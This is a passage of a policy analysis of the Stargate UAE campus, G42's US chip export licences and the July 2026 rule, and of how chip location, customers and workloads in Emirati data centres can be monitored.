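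Epoch AI estimates that the first phase's 200 megawatts can power 253,000 H100-equivalents. Each GB300 processor counts as about 2.5 H100s, so that is about 100,000 processors at about 2 kilowatts each, including their share of the servers and network. Epoch AI assumes that the 200 megawatts covers only computing equipment, not cooling, which is consistent with the phrase "computing capacity" in Khazna's announcement. If the figure covered the whole site, there would be power for fewer chips.

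G42 has not published an overhead factor. The table uses 1.3, an assumption that allows for Abu Dhabi's heat.

| Announced power | GB300 processors, if the figure excludes cooling | GB300 processors, if the figure includes cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MW (first phase) | 100,000 | 77,000 |
| 1 GW (Stargate UAE) | 500,000 | 385,000 |
| 5 GW (whole campus) | 2.5 million | 1.9 million |

Raising the overhead factor from 1.2 to 1.4 would only moderately reduce the number of processors in the first phase, from 83,000 to 71,000 with cooling included. The type of chip is the bigger uncertainty for the full campus. Epoch AI expects the last 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE to provide about 75 per cent more computing power per megawatt than the first 200, because the later buildings would get newer chips. Each of those chips may also draw more power, so the site might hold fewer of them and still provide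 more computing power.

The licence for 35,000 GB300s is harder to convert into megawatts because it is unclear what counts as one GB300. Nvidia uses the name for a module that pairs one general-purpose processor with two AI processors. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* refers to "Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", where "Blackwell chips" suggests single AI processors but "GB300s" could mean the paired modules. The licence therefore covers either 35,000 AI processors, which need 70 megawatts (91 with cooling), or 70,000, which need 140 megawatts (182 with cooling).

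TNW calls the 35,000 licensed GB300s "systems", but Nvidia also sells a 72-processor rack as a GB300 system. The licence can't cover 35,000 racks, because they would need five gigawatts, the power of the whole planned campus.

Most public accounts treat the 35,000 as single processors. Al Mubarak did so in December 2025 when he compared them with the "couple of thousand" chips that the UAE then had, by which he probably meant chips in Emirati hands. Core42's main Nvidia cluster works out at about 1,300 H100s, because the 185,712 "processors" that Middle East AI News lists must be processor cores. In January 2026, Peng Xiao said that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online. That fits better if the 35,000 are pairs, unless American companies were bringing in chips under their own licences. Single processors seem more likely, but only BIS or G42 could confirm this.

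By the same arithmetic, the quota does not currently limit the campus. A full year's quota of 500,000 GB300s would fill all of Stargate UAE, and three years' worth would need three gigawatts before cooling. The first two buildings have room for about a fifth of one year's quota. Until G42 builds much more, even a strict American licensing officer would have little to refuse, unless the chips were going to other Emirati sites.

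The first phase is large by most countries' standards, but not by American ones. Its 253,000 H100-equivalents would give it about three times the estimated computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger, but 17 per cent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The full gigawatt, at just over two million H100-equivalents, would exceed Colossus 2's present size by more than a third, but it will not be complete before 2028, and American sites will have grown by then. Stargate's first American site, in Abilene, Texas, is planned at about 1.2 gigawatts, so Stargate UAE is about the size of one large American project. All five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi would be about four times Abilene's planned capacity, but four of them have no announced tenant or completion date.

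### Cost and electricity

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion, or about $76,000 per processor. It gives a price of roughly $40,000 for a B300, which is the same processor in a different server. At that price the chips alone would cost about $4 billion, so more than half of the money for the first phase would go to Nvidia. For the whole of Stargate UAE, TNW gives $30 billion and Epoch AI $37.9 billion. Epoch AI's figure is a modelled estimate that includes chips Nvidia may not have priced yet, so a gap is not surprising.

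Some of OpenAI's money may also come from the Gulf. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If Emirati funds invest in OpenAI and OpenAI pays G42 for computing power, some of that money will return to Abu Dhabi. This is legal and fairly common in the AI industry, but it makes OpenAI's payments weaker evidence of demand from outside customers.

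At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). On that basis, the first 200 megawatts would need about 1 per cent of current demand, and Stargate UAE 5 per cent. The UAE can probably supply those without much difficulty, but the remaining four gigawatts would need new power stations or a large shift of existing supply.

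The governments plan to use nuclear, solar and gas power but have not published the shares. The Barakah reactors already supply Emirati homes and businesses. If the campus took that power, those customers would need other electricity, most likely from gas. Solar power needs storage. Masdar, the state renewable energy company, is building a plant in Abu Dhabi with 5.2 gigawatts of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver one gigawatt around the clock. The five-gigawatt campus would need five such plants, or more if that figure excludes cooling. Gas is therefore likely to supply much of the later growth, regardless of any official promises about carbon emissions.

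### Finished buildings and running chips

Construction has moved quickly, though more slowly than the developers forecast. Land clearing began in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. By October Khazna had bought all the equipment with long delivery times and expected to finish the full gigawatt within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). By December more than 5,000 people were working on the site, and Al Mubarak promised that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026.

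That quarter passed without an opening. On 8 December, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna had completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. The facility is now entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The 300 megawatts in the headline of MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) include a separate 100-megawatt site in Ajman, another emirate. A delay of a few months is small for a project of this size, particularly in a year when Iran threatened to attack the site.

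Before a data centre begins normal operation, engineers commission it by testing the power supply, back-up systems and cooling, often with electric heaters in place of servers. Technicians then install the racks, connect them and look for faulty parts. Operators can open a data centre in stages, so some chips might be in use within weeks while other halls stay empty for months.

Mujtaba reported in *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* that the UAE embassy in Washington announced in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived in the UAE. The embassy did not say they had reached the campus, whose buildings were unfinished, so they may have gone into storage or to another data centre. Epoch AI's directory listed no power in use at the campus on 18 November. Its entry for 1 December describes both buildings as operational, but this is a forecast,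 and the latest satellite image behind it dates from November 2025. A newer image showing the cooling equipment at work, or a statement from OpenAI that it was serving customers from the site, would be much better evidence that the campus was operating.

The rest of Stargate UAE will probably take longer than Epoch AI projects. Epoch's median date for the full gigawatt is January 2028. Its optimistic case, with completion in the third quarter of 2027, assumed that work on eight more buildings would start in December 2025, but a year later Khazna was only mobilising for the next phase. The first two buildings took about 18 months from land clearing to completion. If Khazna started the other eight together in early 2027 and built them at the same speed, it would finish in the second half of 2028, just meeting its three-year target. Building them in several phases, as Khazna has planned, would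 probably take until 2029 or later.

### How Saudi Arabia's Humain compares

Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, received its chip licence on the same day as G42, for the same number of chips and under similar security and reporting conditions. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the two approvals as parts of one American policy of "Compute Diplomacy". Saudi Arabia had also pledged to invest $600 billion in the US, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised the pledge to nearly $1 trillion in November 2025, when Saudi Arabia and the US signed further agreements and Washington approved the chips. In both Saudi Arabia and the UAE, a state-backed company got approval for chips soon after its government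 had promised to invest in the US.

The UAE has concentrated on one campus, with OpenAI as the main user of its first part, while Humain has signed separate agreements with several chip companies and customers. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*, a news summary, mentions a Humain data centre of about 500 megawatts with xAI, now part of SpaceX, as its first customer. It also lists plans for about 600,000 Nvidia processors and for AMD chips that could draw up to a gigawatt by 2030. At 2 kilowatts each, the Nvidia processors alone would need 1.2 gigawatts before cooling. Humain's licence covered about 6 per cent of those processors, so its plans depended even more than G42's on later approvals. However, using both Nvidia and AMD makes Humain less dependent on one chip designer.

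The UAE accepted a more specific obligation than Saudi Arabia, since its promise to match data-centre capacity ties its spending in the US to what it builds at home. It has also received more, because the July 2026 rule that gave G42 temporary licence-free access applied only to the UAE and so excluded Saudi Arabia's Humain. Saudi Arabia pledged a comparable sum, so the UAE's longer record of removing Chinese equipment and its military cooperation with the US may explain the difference better than the size of its pledge.

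## How American chips get permission to enter the UAE

G42 obtained its licence for Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, almost two years after it promised to stop buying from Huawei. Since July 2026 it has not needed a licence for such chips, but this permission expires on 6 April 2027. Microsoft was importing advanced chips for its own data centres in the UAE long before G42 got its licence, and Microsoft's current permission has no end date.

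### What G42 gave up first

G42 had bought servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei, but announced in 2023 that it would phase out such purchases (Fortune, 2023). It also owned shares in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's parent, ByteDance. In February 2024 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that the company had sold all its Chinese investments.

American officials had to decide how far to believe this. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* relays a Wall Street Journal story about Jonny Gannon, a former CIA operative who first investigated G42's links with China and later helped Abu Dhabi meet Washington's security demands. According to TNW, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that, after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its ties to China to the best of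 his knowledge. His caution was reasonable, because an inspector can see whether Huawei servers have left a building, but informal business contacts are much harder to check.

### Microsoft's investment and its own chips

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 moved work onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, and both governments advised on it closely. The agreement's force depends on what Microsoft may do if G42 breaks a standard, such as whether it may suspend G42's access to Azure.

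CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* points out that the Biden administration supported this partnership while tightening chip controls. The controls gave G42 good reason to accept an American partner that could obtain advanced chips and would supervise their use.

Microsoft obtained licences for its own Emirati data centres under both the Biden and Trump administrations. Axios reported in December 2024 that the first required Microsoft to bar entry to employees of Chinese organisations and people from other countries under US arms embargoes. In November 2025 Microsoft said that the Biden-era licences had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of GB300s.

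If Microsoft based these figures on rated processing power, the first group equals about 6,800 H100s and the second about 19,000 H100s, or about 7,600 GB300s. Together they would have a little over half the computing power that the old AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country over three years.

G42 also wanted to own chips. In October 2025, after the first approvals had reportedly left it out, a spokesperson said the company had the procedures to house and own them safely, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

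### The licence of November 2025

A month later, the Commerce Department approved G42's purchase of up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 said it would run the chips under its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system that follows Commerce Department guidelines. Peng Xiao also promised that the company would keep matching in the US what it built in the UAE.

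According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), 35,000 chips would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts. This supports reading the licence as covering 35,000 single processors.

A licence gave BIS close control, because it covered a limited number of chips and officials could attach conditions to it. G42 would have had to apply again for more chips, which also made the process slow. Officials disagreed about G42, partly because it might serve Chinese customers, and each new application could reopen the argument. By July 2026 G42 had still received only its first batch.

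Meanwhile, G42 had agreed to build a system that would let American officials monitor its clusters. After the two governments met on 26 March, the State Department reaffirmed "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

### Why Washington stopped requiring licences

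The war with Iran, which began at the end of February, probably changed this. TNW cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, approached the White House directly after the war started. BIS eased the rules in July, and its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) lists Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the US name for the strikes on Iran, among the reasons. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to match its data-centre investments in the US.

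Just Security argues that Washington got little in return, because the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. That argument gives too little weight to Emirati help in the war, which mattered to the administration, but the help doesn't make chips in Abu Dhabi any safer from misuse than they were in June. Senate Banking Democrats suspect another motive, and their *American National Security for Sale* links a series of policies favouring the UAE to an Emirati investment in a Trump family company.

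The new system had a more practical advantage for the administration, which no longer had to argue about each sale. A former Commerce official told Reuters that the system leaves no room for internal debate over licences for companies like G42 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

### What the July rule does

The rule, which took effect on 10 July 2026, moves the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group of close partners. This makes more licence exceptions available for exports to the UAE and lets American companies support Emirati drone programmes more freely. Emirati government bodies also become eligible for some cybersecurity products under a licence exception that previously excluded them. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes that BIS did not draw attention to this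 change, although the exception covers intrusion software and network surveillance tools.

According to Freifeld, the UAE is the only A:5 country outside the multilateral export control regimes. In these four regimes, supplier countries agree on which goods to control: the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missile technology, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological items, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods. A country's membership gives Washington some assurance that its government will control sensitive goods much as the US does. For the UAE, BIS relies instead on its own approval of individual recipients, which it has listed in a new supplement to the EAR, Supplement No. 8.

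Leaving D:4 would normally have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips, but BIS kept the requirement in two ways. For the less powerful controlled chips, it added the UAE by name to the provision that requires a licence. For the most powerful chips, such as the GB300, it relied on the worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, as the law firm Covington explains. BIS had stopped enforcing that worldwide requirement for most countries more than a year earlier but announced that it would keep applying it to the UAE.

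A shipment is exempt only if the "ultimate consignee and all end users" are on the list of approved entities. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods. The table also shows who may use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for certain military items, satellites and other sensitive goods.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | STA? | Expiry |
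|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| State-owned corporations, government contractors and other unlisted companies | No | No | Not applicable |

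The exclusion of state-owned corporations matters because the state owns so much of the UAE's economy. A ministry can import chips without a licence, but the national oil company needs one. Some well-known American companies also need a licence. Anthropic, for example, would need one to install its own chips in Abu Dhabi, although it could rent capacity there from Amazon or Google.

The American companies' approval covers all their subsidiaries, but G42's entry names only one, G42 Cloud Technology, and not Khazna, the subsidiary building the Abu Dhabi campus. This makes no difference if Khazna provides only the building and electricity, but if it took delivery of the servers itself, a careful exporter would ask BIS first.

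G42's exclusion from STA may also affect its American investments. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that foreign investors eligible for STA can avoid some mandatory filings with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign takeovers for security risks. For now, the Emirati government could benefit from this exemption, but G42 could not.

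Neither the list nor the rest of the export regulations limits the number of chips. But the reported quota of 500,000 a year may still apply through the May 2025 framework between the two governments, since BIS describes the rule as consistent with that framework.

### Four shipments

Suppose a server maker in Texas has four orders from Abu Dhabi for 1,000 GB300 processors each, and each buyer will use the chips itself. The table shows how the July rule applies to deliveries before and after G42's approval expires.

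| Buyer | Delivery in January 2027 | Delivery in May 2027, if BIS does nothing more | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary | No licence | No licence | Its parent is on the list, with no expiry date |
| G42 | No licence | Licence | Its approval ends on 6 April |
| MGX | Licence | Licence | BIS favours its applications but has not put it on the list |
| A private Emirati bank | Licence | Licence | It is not on the list |

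The server maker would also have to check the rules on forbidden uses and users, which the list does not override, and the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

MGX cannot fully rely on the promise of favourable review, which Morgan Lewis notes appears only in the explanatory part of the Federal Register notice, not in the regulation itself. Officials still have to approve each transaction, and BIS could abandon the policy without amending the regulation.

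The bank can get chips of its own by applying for an ordinary licence or by asking BIS for an advisory opinion that would put it on the list. The rule gives the Secretary of Commerce 30 days to decide a request for an opinion, and BIS another five to notify the applicant. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what a request should contain, but BIS will consider an applicant's record and ability to comply.

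The bank could also rent computing time from Microsoft's subsidiary. This probably would not require a licence, because the EAR define an end user as the party that receives and uses the goods, and the bank would never receive the chips. But if Microsoft later sold its old servers to the bank, the sale would need a licence, because the requirement covers transfers within the UAE as well as imports.

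Middlemen do not have to be on the list. A distributor in Dubai could buy the Microsoft order and forward it, as long as Microsoft's subsidiary was the final recipient and user. This suits the way companies sell servers, but it also means the exporter must be sure where the goods will end up.

At Stargate UAE, G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Both companies are on the list, so a January delivery needs no licence. In May, a delivery to G42 would need one even if OpenAI were the only user. OpenAI or Oracle could take delivery and own the chips instead, but the buyer would then have to pay for hardware that G42 was expected to finance. The expiry date gives the partners a reason to shift ownership of later chips to the American companies, even if nobody buys a share of G42.

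### Security without licence conditions

Just Security mainly objects that the rule now lets G42 buy chips without the security conditions that Commerce attached to the first 35,000. It adds that limits on remote use from China also disappear, because they were part of those licences. The chips that G42 received under the November 2025 licence presumably remain subject to its terms. For later chips, BIS has lost its most direct way to set requirements for a particular site or customer.

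The practical loss may be smaller for now, because G42 wants BIS to renew its approval in April and so has good reason to treat the new chips as carefully as the old ones. Its agreement with Microsoft also still applies, and BIS can remove a company from the list. But these safeguards depend on G42 continuing to want something from Washington, and an official who discovers a breach may find it harder to act if the company hasn't broken a written condition.

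The text sets no quota on chips, but G42's access is much more limited in practice. Its approval lasts 270 days, and the campus's first two buildings have room for only a fraction of the millions of chips that Just Security suggests companies like G42 can now buy. Just Security's description of G42's access as "near-unfettered" is therefore true mainly of the text.

### What happens on 6 April 2027

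The Federal Register notice gives two slightly different accounts of the expiry. According to its explanatory part, G42 and Core42 must apply for a new approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April. Under the regulation itself, which doesn't mention becoming a U.S. company, the approval ends automatically on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS".

Covington's summary of the rule implies that a change of nationality would be enough to prevent the expiry. The law firm Steptoe follows the regulation more closely and mentions only a notice from BIS. If G42 completed a sale to American investors on 5 April but BIS published nothing, a cautious exporter would therefore stop shipping the next day. BIS could also extend the approval without any sale.

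If G42 has not become an American company by then, it can ask for a new approval by the same route as the Emirati bank. It would need to apply by about 2 March to be sure of an answer before the deadline. It could also return to individual licences, as in 2025, and accept the delays.

An expiry would not require G42 to switch off or return anything, because the licence requirement applies to deliveries and transfers. G42 so has a strong incentive to take delivery of as many chips as it can before April, even if some have to be stored until the next buildings are ready. But Nvidia must have chips to sell, and stored chips lose value as newer ones come out. Stockpiling would protect G42 for a year or so, but not through the construction of a five-gigawatt campus.

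### Talks about selling G42

On 15 July, within days of the rule, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. According to Just Security, Emirati officials had reportedly promised in private that G42 would "become a U.S. company, mostly owned by U.S. investors".

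On 3 September Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) cited Bloomberg on G42's exploratory talks with potential investors to raise billions of dollars. A day later Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had discussed selling a majority of the company to American firms. The options included bringing in an American majority shareholder and setting up a new company in the US. G42 told Bloomberg that it does not comment on confidential discussions, and the people who described the talks said nobody had made a final decision.

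No sale appears to have followed by early December, four months before the deadline. A buyer would need time to value a company whose main project depends on the approval the sale is supposed to secure. The buyer and seller might therefore agree on a price that changes if BIS refuses approval, or ask BIS to decide before they complete the sale.

### What American ownership would change

The rule does not define "U.S. company", as both Squire Patton Boggs and Morgan Lewis note. At least three tests are possible, and G42 could pass one while failing another.

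The first possible test is where the company is incorporated. Elsewhere in the EAR, a company organised under American law counts as a "U.S. person" whoever owns it, so a new Delaware holding company with only Emirati shareholders would qualify, while an Abu Dhabi company with an American majority shareholder would not. BIS could instead look at where the company is headquartered, as it did for the eight American companies on the list, or at who owns most of the shares, as in the promise that Just Security reports. The two options in the Bloomberg story seem designed to meet different tests, which suggests that G42 may not know either which test BIS will use.

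American ownership of G42 would add little to Washington's authority over the chips, because the EAR apply to a chip wherever it is and whoever owns it. It could add a good deal to Washington's authority over the company. If G42's parent were organised in the US, American sanctions would bind it directly, prosecutors could bring cases against it more easily, and courts could order it to hand over data it controlled abroad. Fewer of these powers would apply if G42 remained an Abu Dhabi company with American shareholders, although US sanctions on Iran, for example, also cover foreign companies that Americans own or control.

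Emirati law would apply to the data centres in either case. An American order to disclose a customer's records could conflict with an Emirati order to keep them secret, and staff living in Abu Dhabi would have to choose which to obey.

The rights attached to shares matter more than the number of shares. Sheikh Tahnoon was G42's chairman and controlling shareholder in November 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake are already investors. If an American fund bought 60 per cent of the shares but the sheikh kept most of the votes, he would still control the company. CFIUS might then still treat it as foreign, because its definition depends on control.

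A sale would change more if the new owners could appoint the chief executive, refuse customers and decide who had administrator access to the clusters. BIS should ask to see these terms before it extends the approval, because they would show how much control had moved to the US. It should also ask where the buyer's money comes from, since Gulf state funds are large investors in American private equity.

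American owners would earn more when G42 rented out more computing power, so they would probably press Washington for more chips and lighter conditions. A company with American shareholders might find it easier to get Congress to listen than one chaired by a foreign security official. American ownership might therefore improve compliance inside G42 but make a breach politically harder to punish.

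An American G42 would probably have better access to chips than it has now, but becoming American would not guarantee it. TNW overstates the security G42 would gain when it argues that ownership is the only structure that does not need renewing and would turn a licence into "a property right". The eight American companies' permission has no expiry date, but Squire Patton Boggs points out that the whole arrangement is administrative and the US can revise it quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's foreign business with one letter, even though Anthropic is American.

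A restructured G42 might also find it easier to expand. If it qualified for the November 2026 rule's exemption for companies with an American parent, it could build data centres in Malaysia on terms that an Emirati-owned competitor would not get.

Washington would have to decide whether to give G42 an open-ended approval in return for a sale. An approval for two or three years would give officials time to see who really ran the company.

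## Monitoring and security inside the data centres

An open-ended approval for G42 would leave American officials relying mainly on what they can see inside its data centres. G42 offers them the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of security controls around its American chips, and the common operating picture, a shared view of where those chips are and who uses them. Its Assurance Compute Framework combines the two with new tracking technology. G42 presents only the RTE as already working.

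### The Regulated Technology Environment

Accounts of who designed the RTE differ slightly. In November 2025 G42 said it had "pioneered" the system and had approval for it under BIS guidelines, but three months later it said it had developed the RTE under the guidance of the US and Emirati governments. In *Verifying the Stack* (2026), the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal discloses that its team worked on the design while at another company. The American networking company Cisco (2025) announced that it would be the RTE's technology integrator.

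The RTE also has a commercial purpose. Core42's general counsel, Roopal Jobanputra, said in The Circuit's *Core42 walks tightrope between AI growth and global regulation* (2025) that the company developed the RTE to keep data in the UAE and that it acts as a "sovereign wrapper" around cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. Many of the same controls can keep an Emirati ministry's data private and show American officials who uses the chips, but the two purposes conflict if an American official wants to know what the ministry has been doing.

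G42 lists access controls, staff screening, continuous logging and separation of systems. It says these follow the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. NIST, the US standards agency, sets low, moderate and high baselines for that catalogue, and G42 doesn't say which one it meets.

### The common operating picture and Pax Silica

G42 announced on 23 February 2026 that its "common operating picture" would give continuous, verifiable information on the location, control and authorised use of its American chips. The term is military and means a single display that several commands share. Under Secretary Helberg told a House committee on 24 February that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about G42's clusters, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026).

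G42 had already used the phrase "common operating picture" in November 2025, when it said its chip licence built on one that the two countries had developed. But G42 still had to build one in February, so the earlier statement probably referred to a shared understanding between officials, not a working system.

The Assurance Compute Framework would add cryptographic tracking of computing use at "token level". In AI, a token is usually a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, though the word can also mean a digital credential. If G42 means text, the records would show how much work a model did, but not what the work was about. A cryptographic signature could prove that nobody had changed a record, but not that the record was accurate to begin with.

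G42 offers the framework as a blueprint for Pax Silica, the State Department's coalition for securing AI and semiconductor supply chains. The UAE signed the coalition's declaration on 15 January 2026, joining Japan, South Korea, Israel, Singapore, Britain and others, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*. The coalition's work also covers shipments to data centres. The State Department wants to spend up to $50 million on a system for checking the credentials and origin of AI shipments, starting with Panama's ports, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Such a system could confirm that a chip had reached Abu Dhabi, but would not show who used it there.

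| | RTE | Common operating picture | Assurance Compute Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | G42, with consultants and guidance from both governments | G42, reportedly to American specifications | G42 |
| Data | Access records, screening results, activity logs | Chip location, physical control and authorised use | The same, plus cryptographic records of computing use |
| Who sees the data | G42; the Commerce Department receives reports under the 2025 licence | "American policymakers", with no agency named | "Relevant regulatory authorities" |
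| Who can act on an alert | G42 | Not published | Not published |
| What is public | A summary of the controls | A short description | A statement of plans |

G42 runs the clusters, so it can stop a job or bar a customer within minutes. BIS can open an investigation or block future deliveries, but it has announced no way to stop a job itself. According to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026), BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, and its chief says enforcement is understaffed. Continuous data from hundreds of thousands of chips would be of little use to BIS unless software or analysts picked out the few events worth investigating.

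### Counting the chips

The oldest control is an inventory. The operator records the serial number of every chip, and inspectors visit to check that the chips are there. They can check a random sample rather than every chip. The first two buildings at the campus could hold about 100,000 chips. If 500 were missing, a random sample of 600 serial numbers would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only a single rack of 72 were missing, inspectors would need to sample about 4,000 for the same chance.

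Inspectors should read each chip's identifying number electronically from the chip itself, because a label can be moved to another machine. Inventories are good for detecting large thefts but poor for detecting misuse, since even a perfect count gives no information about remote users. Chips could also be removed the day after an inspection.

### Checking location from a distance

Location verification can fill the gaps between inspections. A trusted "landmark" server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so:

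maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × response time in milliseconds

If a landmark in Dubai gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen would need nearly 60 milliseconds to reply. The test easily distinguishes the UAE from China, but the area within 300 kilometres of Dubai also includes part of southern Iran. More landmarks would narrow the area. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but a smuggler can't make a distant chip look close without extracting its key or taking control of the landmark's equipment.

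*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. The method would reveal that a chip had moved abroad or stopped responding, but it would not detect a Chinese company renting a chip that had never left Abu Dhabi.

In December 2025 Nvidia described an optional software service that data-centre operators could install to monitor the condition and inventory of their chips. Reuters reported that it could also estimate the chips' location. The service could help an honest operator prove compliance, but it wouldn't expose smugglers, because they wouldn't install it. G42 promises to verify the chips' location but doesn't say how, so it may or may not use Nvidia's service. The July 2026 rule on the UAE doesn't require any such check.

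### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips. It would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a supportive opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a version. In July 2026 the bill was due to go into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The fate of the defence bill, which Congress usually finishes in December, was still uncertain.

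An early text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would accept on-site audits, electronic location checks or certificates from US-headquartered companies that kept continuous control of the chips. Under that version, Microsoft could certify its own chips in Abu Dhabi. G42 could do the same only if it moved its headquarters to the US or became a subsidiary of a company based there, which would give it another reason to restructure.

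Supporters see location checks as a way to export more chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns on AI safety, argues that without them, BIS must choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese chips and approvals that allow large-scale smuggling. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the new features could make the chips and the systems that depend on them less secure.

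How serious this objection is depends on the chip's design. Attackers have little to exploit in a chip that only signs a reply, but much more in one that accepts outside commands. Alvarez & Marsal report that the bill's sponsor has described a system in which chips would need cryptographic licences that expire and must be renewed. This would go beyond the bill's current text and let Washington disable chips after delivery, which it can't do now. Anyone who stole the licensing keys might also be able to disable them.

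### Screening customers

Most misuse that an inventory fails to detect would come through a customer account. Before granting access, an operator reviews the customer's intended use and checks its identity and owners against lists of banned companies. A careful check should catch a Dubai subsidiary whose registered parent is in Shanghai, but it can easily miss a front company with a local owner or someone using a stolen password.

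Resale is harder to deal with. Alvarez & Marsal call it "vicarious use" when an authorised customer provides services to others. A software company in Singapore might rent chips from G42 and serve thousands of businesses, including Chinese ones, without G42 seeing their names. G42 could require the company to screen its users, but would then depend on the company's honesty and competence.

KAUST, a Saudi research university with a supercomputer covered by a US export licence, has a committee that reviews research projects before they use the machine. The committee has existed since 2009, and the university adapted it to the licence's conditions. Committee review works for a university because each project has a named scientist and a written proposal. A commercial cloud that accepts new jobs every few seconds would need to automate most of the review.

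### Logging large workloads

Operators can also monitor how the chips are used. Semafor reports that G42's facilities record activity in real time and can detect changes in computing use that might mean a customer is training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

Very large training runs are hard to hide from a data centre's operator. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the old AI Diffusion Rule, would occupy 10,000 GB300 processors for almost four months at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The processors would also exchange data in a regular pattern, quite unlike the traffic of a service answering separate questions. A customer could try to hide the run by splitting it between accounts or data centres, but this would slow it down.

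Logs are much less useful for smaller jobs. Adapting an existing model to write malicious code might take a few dozen chips for a few days, and in the logs it would look like adapting a model for customer service. To tell the two jobs apart, G42 would have to read customers' data, which many customers would refuse to allow and data-protection law may forbid.

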